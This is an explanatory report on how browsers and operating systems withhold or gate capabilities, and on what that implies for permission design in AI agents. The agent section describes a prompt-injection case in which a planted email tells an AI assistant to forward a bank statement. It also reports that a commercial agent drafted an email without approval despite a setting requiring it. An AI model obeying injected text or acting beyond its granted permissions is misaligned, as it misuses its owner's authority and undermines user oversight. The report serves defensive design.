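# Withholding capabilities from general platforms as a security principle, and what it implies for AI agents

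## What does it mean for a platform to withhold a capability?

A web page cannot read an arbitrary file on the user's computer. It can include a button that opens a file chooser, but the browser draws the chooser, and the page receives only what the user picks. A script cannot pick a file for the user, because setting the chooser's value from a script has no effect, according to *&lt;input type="file"&gt; HTML attribute value* in MDN, a reference manual that many web developers use. The web page also doesn't learn where the chosen file is stored. The browser puts a made-up path, C:\fakepath\, before the file's name so that malicious software cannot work out how the user's files are organized.

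Browser makers chose this limit. Maynard (2011) wrote on a web-standards mailing list that browsers enforced it "very clearly and very deliberately". In the same exchange, in January 2011, Bjartur Thorlacius argued instead that a page should be able to open any file the user's account could open, and that users should restrict access to files through the operating system.

Platforms such as browsers, operating systems and app stores run or distribute software that the platform's makers did not write and do not fully trust. In this report, a capability is something that software can do through a platform, such as reading a file or sending data to a USB device, and never a model's skill. A platform withholds a capability when it leaves it out of what some class of software can do, so that users cannot grant it to that software. A platform gates a capability when it offers it only after a condition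 is met, such as the user clicking "Allow", a reviewer approving the app, or the user completing an extra installation step. Platform makers also sometimes take a capability back by removing or narrowing something that software already relies on.

### What makes a refusal hold

A platform that withholds a capability needs a way to enforce that decision, usually a sandbox, which is an enforced boundary around a program that limits what the program can reach. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, say their code is too large for anyone to reason about how all of it behaves on every possible input. They therefore use a sandbox to get "hard guarantees" about what a piece of code can do regardless of its input.

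*Security Architecture* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes how this works in Chromium. The main browser process has the same access to the computer as the user. A separate rendering engine interprets pages and runs their scripts, and it has to send a request to the browser process whenever it needs the disk or the network. An attacker who uses a bug to take over the rendering engine still cannot install a program or read the user's tax returns without getting a request past the browser process. In the paper's review of recent browser vulnerabilities, about 70% of the most serious ones (those that let an attacker run code of their choosing) were in the rendering engine. Firefox also runs web content in a low-rights process. This protection depends on the operating system, since a Windows bug that skips the normal security checks would let malware out. It also doesn't protect a user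 who types a password into a fake bank site.

The sandbox separates web pages from the computer, and browsers separate sites from one another by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. The http and https versions of a site are different origins, and so are two hosts under the same domain name. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the current HTML standard, calls origins "the fundamental currency of the web's security model". Under the same-origin policy, content from one origin can interact freely with other content from that origin, but the browser restricts what it can do with anything else. A script on a games site therefore cannot read the account balance that a bank's site is showing in the next tab. The policy deliberately allows some interaction between origins. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) explains that any origin may display another's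 images, run its scripts and send it requests; a browser that blocked all such requests would also block hyperlinks.

Barth warns against giving a new web feature to one page while withholding it from another page in the same origin, as designers are often tempted to do. Browsers do not isolate pages within an origin, so the page that lacks the privilege can usually get it through the page that has it. Beyond browsers, too, a platform can withhold a capability from a class of software only if it already isolates that class from everything that has the capability.

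### Four principles from 1975

Much of the reasoning behind such designs goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial written when many people shared one computer. They call preventing all unauthorised use a negative requirement. To prove that a system meets it, one would have to show that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Four of them matter most for withholding capabilities.

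The best-known principle is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A calculator, for example, doesn't need access to the address book. The principle limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. In one of the paper's examples, an airline might let its reservation agents make and cancel bookings but withhold the power to print a passenger list. A police request for the list would then have to go to the right level of management.

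Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless specified conditions for allowing it are met. The argument for this is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. A bug in a mechanism that grants access tends to keep out someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a bug in a mechanism that blocks access tends to let in someone it should have stopped, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

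Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Economy of mechanism requires protection mechanisms to be small and simple, because ordinary use does not exercise improper access paths. People have to find those paths by reading the code line by line, which they can only do if there is not much of it. Chromium's engineers followed the same logic when they kept the browser process from interpreting web pages. Withholding a function from web pages leaves that process with one fewer kind of request to check correctly.

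Saltzer and Schroeder presented their design principles as warnings of potential trouble rather than absolute rules. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of the profession, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Most desktop programs violate least privilege by default. A text editor opened to edit one document can usually also read and delete the user's photographs, because it runs with the user's permissions. This is ambient authority, which a program has simply because of who runs it, without anyone granting it for a specific purpose.

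*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard account of how this goes wrong, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates source code into runnable code) was kept in a system directory named SYSX. Users could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX named STAT, so the engineers gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had a licence to write files in SYSX.

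Hardy shows that the obvious repairs do not work. The compiler could reject names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject names in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could reject BILL, but that was not the only sensitive file in the directory. The engineers added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but they soon found applications that needed more than two. The rule for opening a file took fourteen logical operators the last time Hardy wrote it down.

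Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. A program that is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy. He proposed an unforgeable ticket that both names a file and authorises its holder to use it. (The literature calls this ticket a "capability", a different sense from the one above.) The compiler would hold a ticket for STAT, and the user would have to give it another for the output file, which a user without a ticket for BILL could not do for that file.

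Barth describes ambient authority on the web in similar terms. A browser grants a script authority based on where its page came from, not on which objects someone has given it. If an attacker inserts a script into a hospital's page, the script runs with the site's full authority and may be able to read the patient's records. The file chooser is closer to Hardy's tickets, because choosing a file both names it and authorises access to it.

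### Agents, tools and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that the agent may call, such as a shell (which runs typed commands), a browser, a mailbox or a payment service. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime, an ordinary program around the model, passes the model this request and descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs a structured request for the weather tool. The runtime parses that request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The process then repeats with the spreadsheet tool.

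The model only produces text, and the runtime carries out the actions. Whoever builds the runtime can therefore withhold a tool in the strict sense, because a request for a missing tool has no effect. Writing "never send email" into the agent's instructions is much weaker. Pirch and colleagues point out that such an instruction works only through the model and that later text can override it.

Later text can override it through prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a page, file or message as instructions. Suppose an agent with access to a mailbox is summarising the morning's messages, and one contains an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. If the agent complies, it becomes a confused deputy, using its owner's authority on behalf of a stranger. Hardy's compiler received its file name through a separate channel, but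 Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context.

An affordance is anything that an agent's surroundings let it do, whether or not anyone offered it as a tool. Affordances matter for agents because, unlike most apps, agents work out their next step as they go. A developer may provide a shell so that an agent can run tests, but the agent can also use that shell to delete files, or to send email with a password that somebody left in a configuration file. Withholding the email tool from such an agent repeats the mistake that Barth describes, because nothing stops the agent from sending email through the shell.

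### From never offered to open to all

A platform maker has several choices between refusing a capability outright and giving it to everyone. The table lists the options from strictest to loosest. An entitlement is a right written into an app's signature. The operating system checks for this right, and the app cannot grant it to itself. A picker is a chooser, drawn by the platform, that lets the user give an app one item instead of a whole class of items. A permission prompt is a dialog in which the user allows or refuses a capability.

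| Choice | A function at that step | What it takes to get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never offered | A web page opening any file on the disk by its path | Nothing suffices |
| Only the platform's own software | Using the disk with the user's full access, as Chrome's browser process does | Being part of the browser |
| Reviewed apps | Appearing on a car's dashboard screen through Apple's CarPlay | An entitlement, for which the developer applies to Apple |
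| Narrowed form | A website keeping files in a private store of its own | Doing without the user's real files |
| Picker | Uploading a photo to a website | The user selects the photo |
| Permission prompt | A website learning the user's location | The user clicks "Allow" |
| Open to all | A website showing an image from another site | Nothing |

Real designs mix these, for example by withholding a small part of a capability that is otherwise gated. Chrome for Developers' *The File System Access API* (2024) documents functions that let a text editor on a web page open a file from the disk, change it and save it in place. The user selects the file in a picker, and a permission prompt appears when the editor tries to save over the original. Some locations, such as core operating system folders, can stay off limits even if the user selects them, and the browser then asks for a different folder.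 Kruisselbrink (2019), in *[Native File System] Restrict access to sensitive directories*, added a refusal of this kind to Chromium, covering sensitive directories and any folder that contains one.

The parent-folder rule addresses a weakness of pickers, which protect users only to the extent that they understand how much they are sharing. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple raised this objection in 2008 to a proposal to let pages request a whole directory. He wrote that choosing one file to upload carries fairly low risk, since the page gets only that file's bytes. The proposed directory chooser opened in the user's home directory, and someone who meant to share a couple of files could easily share everything.

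Platforms can also differ in how far they withhold the same capability. Since version 86, Chrome and Edge have let a page save over a user's file if the user selects it in the picker and accepts the prompt. Firefox and Safari did not support those functions when Chrome for Developers published its guide in August 2024, but both supported the narrowed form, a private store whose "files" need not correspond to anything the user could find on the disk.

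### How withholding differs from a permission

Withholding a capability differs in kind from putting it behind a very strict permission, so the table is not simply a scale of increasing caution. If users can grant a capability, an attacker can try to persuade them to do so. *Controlling Access to Powerful Web Platform Features*, by the Chromium engineer dominickn, lists two of the dangers: sites may persuade users to grant access they would not otherwise want to grant, and too many prompts cause decision fatigue. How well prompts withstand these dangers is an empirical question, but it does not arise for a withheld capability. A page that claims to be the user's bank, or asks a hundred times, still cannot access the disk, because the user has no way to grant access.

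Aryeh Gregor argued in 2011 that some capabilities need a stronger warning than an ordinary prompt. A site that can read and write arbitrary files could easily go on to run any code, so he thought this access would need a warning about as frightening as the one for installing a program, rather than the mild confirmation browsers use for location.

Withholding a capability also denies it to people with a good reason to use it. In a browser without the file functions, for example, a photo-editing website cannot save changes to the user's original file. The site can offer an edited copy as a download, but according to Chrome for Developers, the download cannot overwrite an existing file. The restriction applies even if the user understands the risk and the site is trustworthy.

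This drawback is a large part of why dominickn wanted powerful functions to be open to every site with a secure connection, with pickers and prompts to control access and limits on scope where a particular function needed them. dominickn even rejected the milder idea of reserving these functions for web apps that the user has installed, because it would force people to install a site before trying it and give every site a reason to push for installation, until requiring installation no longer filtered out any sites.

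Withholding a capability also doesn't remove the user's need for it. People who can't do something on a web page can often install a program that does it, and on most desktop systems that program runs with the user's full ambient authority. Gregor pointed out that if a site can get a user to install a browser plugin, it can get that user to run any program, "so there's no security at all from that point forward". A browser maker who withholds a capability from web pages is therefore betting that most people will go without it, and that the rest will be more careful about installing a program than they would have been about clicking "Allow".

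## Why not let the user decide each time?

Instead of withholding a capability, a platform could ask the user each time. Someone who opens a map website may want directions from where they are standing or be planning a trip for next month, and they know which it is when the browser maker can't tell. A permission prompt also leaves the decision with the person who owns the computer and will live with the result.

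People want different things, so any single rule will be wrong for somebody. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks software from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. The rule would obstruct a traveller who books through a specialist agency, and it would still let software share passport details with an airline for a traveller who never wants them shared.

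Browser makers have long accepted the argument that users should decide because the data and devices are theirs. In its 2008 position paper *APIs, Safety, and User Notifications on The Web*, Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, argued that users should control any sensitive information that goes to a web application, and should be able to review and revoke their permissions easily. At a 2022 workshop of the W3C, the body that develops web standards, the researcher Lukasz Olejnik described permissions as a power given to the user rather than a way to comply with regulations. On this view, a browser maker that withholds a function overrules people about their own files or camera.

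Both arguments assume that people notice a prompt, understand it, and answer it according to what they want. That assumption can be tested.

### What people do with prompts

In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 choose and install apps on their own phones. The 25 thought the study was about how people pick apps, so they had no reason to be more careful than usual.

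Few people looked at the permissions list. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions when they last installed an app. Of the 24 people in the observed group whose attention the researchers could score, 4 looked at the list, 10 knew about it but didn't look, and 10 (42%) didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about it said they used to read it but had stopped.

Users also understood permissions poorly. Of the 302 people who answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, 8 (2.6%) got all three right. The marking was strict, since an answer counted only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers included at least one correct choice. But when Felt and colleagues asked the observed group a simpler question, whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge, 9 of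 25 people answered correctly, no better than guessing. One participant who got it wrong had done some Android programming. To know that an app cannot send messages, a user has to know that Android has a separate permission for sending them, and Android 2.2 had 134 permissions.

Five of the 25 participants, however, paid attention to permissions at least some of the time and could correctly describe at least 70% of those they were shown. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people might protect other users by writing critical reviews, and six participants had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles.

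In Android 6.0, Google replaced the list with prompts that appear while the app is running, so these results describe a design no longer in use. People refuse the newer prompts fairly often. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) summarises Android studies in which users denied about 14% of requests for location and 26–30% of requests for the microphone.

Harbach, a researcher at Google, also measured how people respond to prompts from websites, using data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome over 28 days in June 2023. Four capabilities accounted for 92% of the prompts. Users ignored 42.7% of these prompts, closed 33.9% without answering, allowed 14.6% and denied 8.8%. The share allowed depended heavily on the capability, and also on whether the user had clicked or typed on the page in the five seconds before the prompt appeared.

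| Capability | Allowed, with no recent click or keypress | Allowed, after a click or keypress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notifications | 10.4% | 19.9% |
| Location | 9.0% | 27.4% |
| Microphone | 60.9% | 65.1% |
| Camera | 66.8% | 70.3% |

These numbers partly support prompting users. People allow about two-thirds of camera requests but only about a tenth of notification requests, so they are not clicking "Allow" by reflex. Chrome also keeps the capability switched off when someone ignores or closes the prompt, so inattention causes little more than annoyance. In a questionnaire shown straight after the decision, 73% of respondents who had allowed access gave at least one reason that Harbach counted as rational, such as trusting the site's developer or wanting the feature. However, fewer than 4% of the people who saw an invitation after allowing access responded, and they may well be more careful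 than the rest.

Most permission prompts appear at a bad time. About 84% appeared when the user had not clicked or typed anything in the previous five seconds, often because websites request access as soon as a page loads. Venkat (2026), in *Chrome for Android tests gesture-only permission prompts to block notification popups*, reported that Google was testing a change to Chrome that silences such requests until the user interacts with the page.

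Websites can also influence users' decisions. *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* (Elbitar, Khodayari et al., 2025) compared the explanations that sites display around permission prompts with Chrome's records of what users decided. Grant rates were 18% higher where the explanation had a positive tone, and 41% higher where the site showed an overlay before or alongside the prompt. Some of this may be because sites with good reasons for a request explain it more carefully. But a dishonest site can use an overlay just as easily, and some sites already tell visitors to click "Allow" to prove that they are not robots.

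### Questions that users cannot answer

That trick is one of the examples in Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, in which the Chrome team advises designers of new web functions to look for something better than a prompt. One reason it gives is that the website chooses when a prompt appears. The more interesting one is that some prompts would fail even if the user were patient and attentive.

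For example, a design website might ask for access to the fonts on a visitor's computer so that the visitor can use one of them in a poster. The font files themselves are mostly harmless, but different computers have different fonts installed, so the list of fonts can help a website recognise the same computer again, a technique called fingerprinting. A prompt asking for access to fonts wouldn't lead a user to think of tracking, so even someone who read it carefully and understood every word would have no basis for a decision.

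Better wording in permission prompts would not help much, because a prompt interrupts people and has room for very little text. Mozilla has made a similar argument about some hardware devices. The Chrome team advises that a permission is probably the wrong protection for a capability if users would struggle to understand what it does, how it relates to what they are doing, or why it is risky.

The team thinks prompts work for the camera, the microphone, location and notifications. People can judge whether each is useful to them, for instance by comparing sharing their location with typing in a postcode, and they have a fair idea of how a site could abuse it. Participants in the W3C workshop noted that Firefox users accept a very high share of prompts for video calls, which suggested to them that users understand these prompts. That evidence is ambiguous, because people who had stopped reading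 prompts would also accept most of them.

In *Why Browser Security UI Isn't Specified*, the browser engineer Alex Russell wrote that users are poor at judging risk and that repeated confirmations can produce "dialog blindness". He knew of no approach that consistently helps people understand their choices better while also asking them to make fewer decisions. Partly for this reason, he opposed web standards that fix how a prompt must look, since browser makers need to keep experimenting.

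### Asking for less

For fonts, the Chrome team suggests a picker. The website would receive the user's choice but not the list of fonts. Pickers are more work than a yes-or-no prompt, but people don't seem to mind when they would have taken the extra step anyway. Someone connecting a Bluetooth headset, for example, expects to choose it from a list.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended this idea from choosing files to using the camera, location, text messages and the clipboard. In this design, an app leaves room on its screen for a button that the operating system supplies. Pressing the camera button gives the app permission to take a picture, with no separate prompt.

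It is hard to ensure that a press expresses what the user wants. The app can't change the button's appearance, and the system disables the button unless it is fully visible. The button must also stay in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds before it works, so an app can't move it under a finger that is already moving. The system accepts input only from the physical keyboard, mouse, screen or microphone, which stops software from pressing the button itself. An app could draw a convincing fake button, but pressing it would grant nothing.

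This design matches what many people already expect. Roesner and colleagues surveyed 186 people, mostly men and nearly all smartphone users. Most thought an app should not be able to use the camera, their location or text messages until they pressed the related button. For the camera and text messages, most also believed phones already worked this way, but Android gave apps permanent access at installation.

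The design would also have suited most apps of the time. The researchers examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 91 needed access to these resources only in direct response to something the user did. With further techniques, such as buttons that grant access on a schedule, only five needed permanent access, including apps that had to react to events such as an incoming text message.

Roesner and colleagues admit that their buttons may in one respect be easier to abuse than an intrusive prompt. A malicious game of noughts and crosses could use location buttons as its noughts, and the player would share their location by making a move.

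Google has since built a related button into its browser. Google's *Chrome 144 beta* describes a location button that a website can place on its page but the browser controls, so a click is a clear sign of what the user wants. In an earlier trial with the video-call company Zoom, a similar button for the camera and microphone cut failures to turn them on by 46.9%, according to Google's *Rethink web permissions*. That figure is evidence that the button helps people who want to grant access, but it doesn't measure whether the button protects those who should refuse.

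A platform maker can sometimes avoid asking the user by providing less detailed data. An ambient light sensor measures how bright the user's surroundings are. Participants in the W3C workshop noted that websites could now get a reading with only two possible values from it without needing permission, and that this was enough for most uses.

Each of these designs withholds something from every site. With the font picker, no site gets the list of fonts, and no site gets the light sensor's exact reading, even if it has a good use for it. The platform maker decides in advance what to withhold from all sites, and the user decides about the rest. This gives the user a smaller role than the argument from ownership suggests, but people can answer the questions left to them.

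### When the software is an agent

Granting access through the user's own actions works less well for AI agents. Someone who presses a camera button wants a photograph at that moment, but people often give an agent a task so that they don't have to press the buttons themselves. The remaining options are to ask them during the task or have them set rules in advance.

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026, chosen from 30 candidates, that were built for tool-calling agents and let permissions vary from user to user. They found three recurring aims. The first is to demand little effort from users, for example by letting them write rules in plain English or by having a model predict what they would want. The second is to express the rules in a precise formal notation, such as labels that mark data as private or public. The third is deterministic enforcement, in which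 ordinary code or the user, not another language model, decides whether an action breaks the rules.

Each aim appeared in about half of the systems, but no system fully met all three. Five of the low-effort systems also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal rules, but none had both. Prudentia, one of the two systems that came closest, has formal rules and deterministic enforcement, but it prompts the user on every query. Michael and Roesner think combining all three aims is technically achievable. But plain English is easy for users because it is imprecise, and a language model that turns it into precise rules can misread what the user meant.

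Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others learn from each decision to allow or deny an action but give users no way to undo that learning, so a single hurried "yes" could apply to every later case.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer. They set up each agent with a new account and, where they could, granted it access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They then gave it tasks under each available setting, revoked the access, and checked whether the agent still had it.

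The products tended towards one of two extremes. Four of the five relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. The ChatGPT chatbot required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail freely.

When the products did not ask the user, they often had a language model review the agent's actions instead, and users could not always tell. The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting suggests that the user will see a prompt every time. Even with it on, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the request marked as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic, Claude's developer. The user could prevent it only by blocking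 the tool entirely. Automatic review was easier to notice in Codex, where it was a visible setting and off by default, but turning it on applied it to every tool in the session. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

### How often people say yes to an agent

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve nearly all of its permission prompts, which helps explain why developers are turning to automatic review. Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

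Chrome users, by comparison, allowed about 15% of prompts from websites. One likely reason is that people can usually ignore a website's request for notifications without losing anything they wanted, while a programmer who ignores Claude Code's prompt holds up their own work. Another is that most of the agent's requests are harmless, as Anthropic points out. A 97% approval rate would be fine if the other 3% included every dangerous request.

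Asking the user each time does not seem to stop most dangerous actions. The developer site Hyrax describes a test by Anthropic in which people reviewed an agent's commands and stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse over time. Anthropic used this comparison to justify making automatic review the default for many of its customers.

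Even a much more careful user would struggle to refuse every harmful request over a long task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests and that an agent under attack makes 20 of them. If each decision is independent, the chance that the user refuses all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of at least one approval. To reduce that chance to 5%, the user would have to wrongly approve only about one in 390 harmful requests.

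The same arithmetic applies to automatic review. A reviewer that stops 89% of harmful requests would let at least one of 20 through about 90% of the time, again assuming independence. Its mistakes are probably not independent, since a reviewer that stops a command once will tend to stop it again. But an attacker can vary the request. As with web pages, repeating a request for a withheld capability achieves nothing, provided that technical enforcement also blocks other ways to get it.

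However, people do not approve everything an agent proposes. Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of these plans. A plan asks the user about what the agent intends to do for them, which is the kind of question the Chrome team recommends, and it comes up far less often than a prompt for each command. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to security, so the figure is better evidence that they read plans than that they spot dangers in them. Approving a plan also does not mean approving the instructions that the agent may later come across in a web page.

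## How have browser makers decided which device access to refuse websites?

Between 2015 and 2021, Google added five functions to Chrome that let a web page exchange data with hardware connected to the visitor's computer. Apple has refused all five in Safari. Mozilla kept all five out of Firefox for years, then accepted Web MIDI in 2022 and Web Serial in 2026. All three companies agreed that these functions carry risks, but Google disagreed with the other two about whether users could judge the danger and what people would do if their browser lacked the functions.

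| Interface | Devices it can reach | Chrome | Firefox on desktop | Safari |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web MIDI | Electronic musical instruments | Since 2015 | Since 2022, with an add-on | Refused |
| Web Bluetooth | Nearby wireless devices, such as heart-rate monitors | Since 2016 | Refused | Refused |
| WebUSB | USB devices of no standard type, such as hobbyists' circuit boards | Since 2017 | Refused | Refused |
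| Web Serial | Circuit boards, 3D printers, power meters | Since 2021 | Since 2026, with an add-on | Refused |
| WebHID | Keyboards, mice, game controllers | Since 2021 | Refused | Refused |

### From a click to raw bytes

Suppose a hobbyist wants to load new software onto a small circuit board from its manufacturer's website. When the hobbyist clicks "Connect", a script on the page requests access to a serial port, a simple connection that carries data one bit at a time. Chrome considers the request only if the page arrived over a secure connection and the user has just interacted with it. The browser then shows a picker listing connected devices, except any on a blocklist, and the hobbyist selects the board and confirms. The page can now exchange data with the board, including on later visits, until the user or the site revokes the permission. *Peripheral Instinct* (Trampert, Hetterich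 and colleagues, 2025) describes broadly the same design for the other interfaces, except that Web MIDI has a one-click prompt instead of the picker.

Like a file picker, a device picker limits the page to one item, but it does not limit what the page does to that item. InfoQ's *Security Concerns for Peripheral APIs on the Web* contrasts Web Bluetooth with location access. A browser's location function only returns the user's position, so a prompt can describe it accurately in a few words. The Web Bluetooth function for writing to a device accepts arbitrary data, and the effect depends on the device. A message to a lamp might change its colour or replace its software.

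### The sixteen functions that WebKit declined

In June 2020 Apple, which leads development of the WebKit browser engine, said that it had declined to implement 16 web functions in Safari, which runs on WebKit (Slashdot, *Apple Declined To Implement 16 Web APIs in Safari*). Seven connect to other hardware: the five in the table, one that scans for Bluetooth devices, and Web NFC, which reads tags held close to a phone. Four read sensors for magnetic fields, ambient light, proximity and location in the background. The other five report facts about the computer or its user, such as battery level, amount of memory and whether the user is idle.

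The blog post *Is WebKit Sabotaging the Future of the Open Web?* (2020) quotes WebKit's developers as saying they had declined these functions "in part due to fingerprinting concerns". This argument is strong for details like the battery level, because a site could read them without the user noticing, and a handful of them can single out one computer. Fingerprinting is also harder to escape than cookies, which people can delete, because they can't easily change details such as how much memory their computer has.

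Fingerprinting is a weaker reason to refuse an interface with a device picker, because the page gets no information about devices the user doesn't select. Apple had other objections to such interfaces. Stachowiak (2020), in *WebKit position on Web NFC*, wrote that a permission prompt did not sufficiently address the "serious security and privacy risks" of that interface. He also thought direct access to hardware would compromise the web's device independence, the idea that a page should work on whatever hardware the visitor owns.

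Apple's wording has since softened. In 2020, WebKit's developers called refusing such features their "first line of defense" against fingerprinting. On WebKit's current page, they list refusal last, after restricting existing functions (Safari no longer lets sites use fonts that the user has installed) and removing old ones. They still list 16 functions there, but say they have decided "to not yet implement" them because of fingerprinting, security and other concerns that they do not yet see how to resolve.

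Alex Russell, who was then leading Google's work on the new functions, gave the most direct reply to the fingerprinting argument in *Platform Adjacency Theory* (2020). He argued that refusing new functions would not make anyone anonymous, because sites could already get more than 32 bits of identifying information about nearly every user from network addresses, screen sizes and similar details. About 32 bits are enough to tell apart 2³², or roughly 4.3 billion, browsers. He is probably right about the browsers of 2020, but WebKit's developers were also trying to reduce what sites could already learn, and each new source of identifying information would have made that harder.

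### Devices that accept commands from any computer

Mozilla objected to WebUSB mainly on safety grounds. *Should The Web Expose Hardware Capabilities?* (Rosenthal, 2021) quotes its official position, in which David Baron wrote that many USB devices "are not designed to handle potentially-malicious interactions" and can have significant effects on the computer they are connected to. Baron concluded that the risks were too broad to explain well enough for users to give informed consent.

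Hardware makers had little reason to build in a check on who was sending commands to a device. Somebody designing a keyboard in 2010, for example, could expect its commands to come from software the owner had installed on their computer. So when a browser passes on a website's commands, the keyboard treats them the same as the owner's. Trampert and colleagues call this a confused deputy attack, with the user's computer as the deputy.

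A permission prompt can't easily convey any of this. Chrome's WebUSB dialog told users that a named site was requesting a connection to a named device. "To do what?" asked Rosenthal, a web developer. Most people think of USB as a cable or socket and don't know it is also a protocol. He considered a franker wording, "Allow this web page to potentially take over your computer", but thought it wouldn't help the developers who wanted WebUSB either, because nobody sensible would click "Yes" without completely trusting both the site and the device.

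Adam Roach, a principal engineer at Mozilla, argued in remarks quoted by InfoQ that the web has to be much safer than installed programs, even if people take the same risk whenever they install one. Most people with any sense of security know that installing a malicious program can be catastrophic, he said, but they don't think of visiting a web page that way. If the web were only as safe as installed programs, following links would be like installing a program from every site along the way.

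Mozilla had distinguished between certified apps and ordinary web content before Google shipped WebUSB. MozillaWiki's *WebAPI/Security/WebUSB*, an early threat analysis, considered USB access for certified apps, which a trusted third party had vouched for. It rated the threat as critical and listed no use cases or way to authorise access for ordinary web content.

### Where refused users go

Google built most of the newer functions through Project Fugu, a collaboration with Microsoft, Intel, Samsung and others to let websites do what installed programs already could. Russell's essay is the fullest defence of the project. He describes the web as a meta-platform, which runs on several operating systems and offers developers one set of functions for all of them. Computers keep gaining features, such as new sensors and radios, and unless the web gains them too, the gap between what computers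 and web pages can do keeps growing.

Developers choose a platform for each new project, and an app that needs one missing function may never appear on the web, even if browsers handle the rest of it well. Users follow the apps, which gives the next developer less reason to choose the web. Russell proposes adding functions "adjacent" to the existing ones, where a few additions would make a whole type of app possible. Video calling is one of his examples. Browsers could already display text and log people in, but they lacked camera access and fast video compression. After they gained these, a lot of video calling began to move from installed programs to web pages.

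When developers can't build something as a web page, they build it as a native program, which users install directly on the operating system. Russell argues that refusing websites a function therefore enlarges the market for software that is less secure, less private and less closely supervised. In a footnote, he says that if browser makers refuse functions on safety grounds, they should also ship a browser that blocks downloads of native programs. He thinks nobody should take their claims at face value until they do.

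Russell accepted limits on websites' access to devices. Project Fugu relied on consent, visible indicators and permissions that users could revoke, and he suggested going further, for instance by capping how many sites a user could grant a particular permission.

Rosenthal agreed with Russell that browser makers who say "no" should also propose something safer. He suggested that browsers ask permission for a specific action, with parameters the browser can verify, instead of for a connection to a device. But he rejected the comparison with native programs. If they are unsafe, he wrote, the right conclusion is to fix them. Users also know roughly when they are installing software and when they are browsing, and that knowledge protects them only as long as the two remain different.

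Some of the disagreement is about facts, since Russell's argument depends on where people go when a browser refuses device access. The available evidence is mostly anecdotal. A Mac user commenting on *Is WebKit Sabotaging the Future of the Open Web?* had to run Chrome to change the settings on a music controller, because they could only be changed on a web page and Safari lacked Web MIDI. In LWN's 2024 discussion *WebSerial for Firefox*, a Firefox user who maintained Chromium described switching to it for a similar reason. Both moved to another browser rather than to a native program. Switching browsers would not have helped on an iPhone at the time, because Apple's rules required every browser to use WebKit.

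Other users have restored the missing functions with extensions. In May 2026, Firefox Browser Add-ons, Mozilla's catalogue of extensions, listed 3,958 users for an experimental extension that adds WebHID to Firefox and requires access to the user's data on all websites. Another WebHID extension there requires the same access, plus permission to exchange messages with programs outside the browser. Nyman's *WebBT*, which adds Web Bluetooth to Firefox on Windows through an extension and a companion program, had 110 users. This is the displacement Russell predicted, since people who wanted a site to reach one device gave an extension access to every site they visit. But these numbers are tiny, and they don't measure how many people gave up or installed the manufacturer's software instead.

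### What attackers could do with the access

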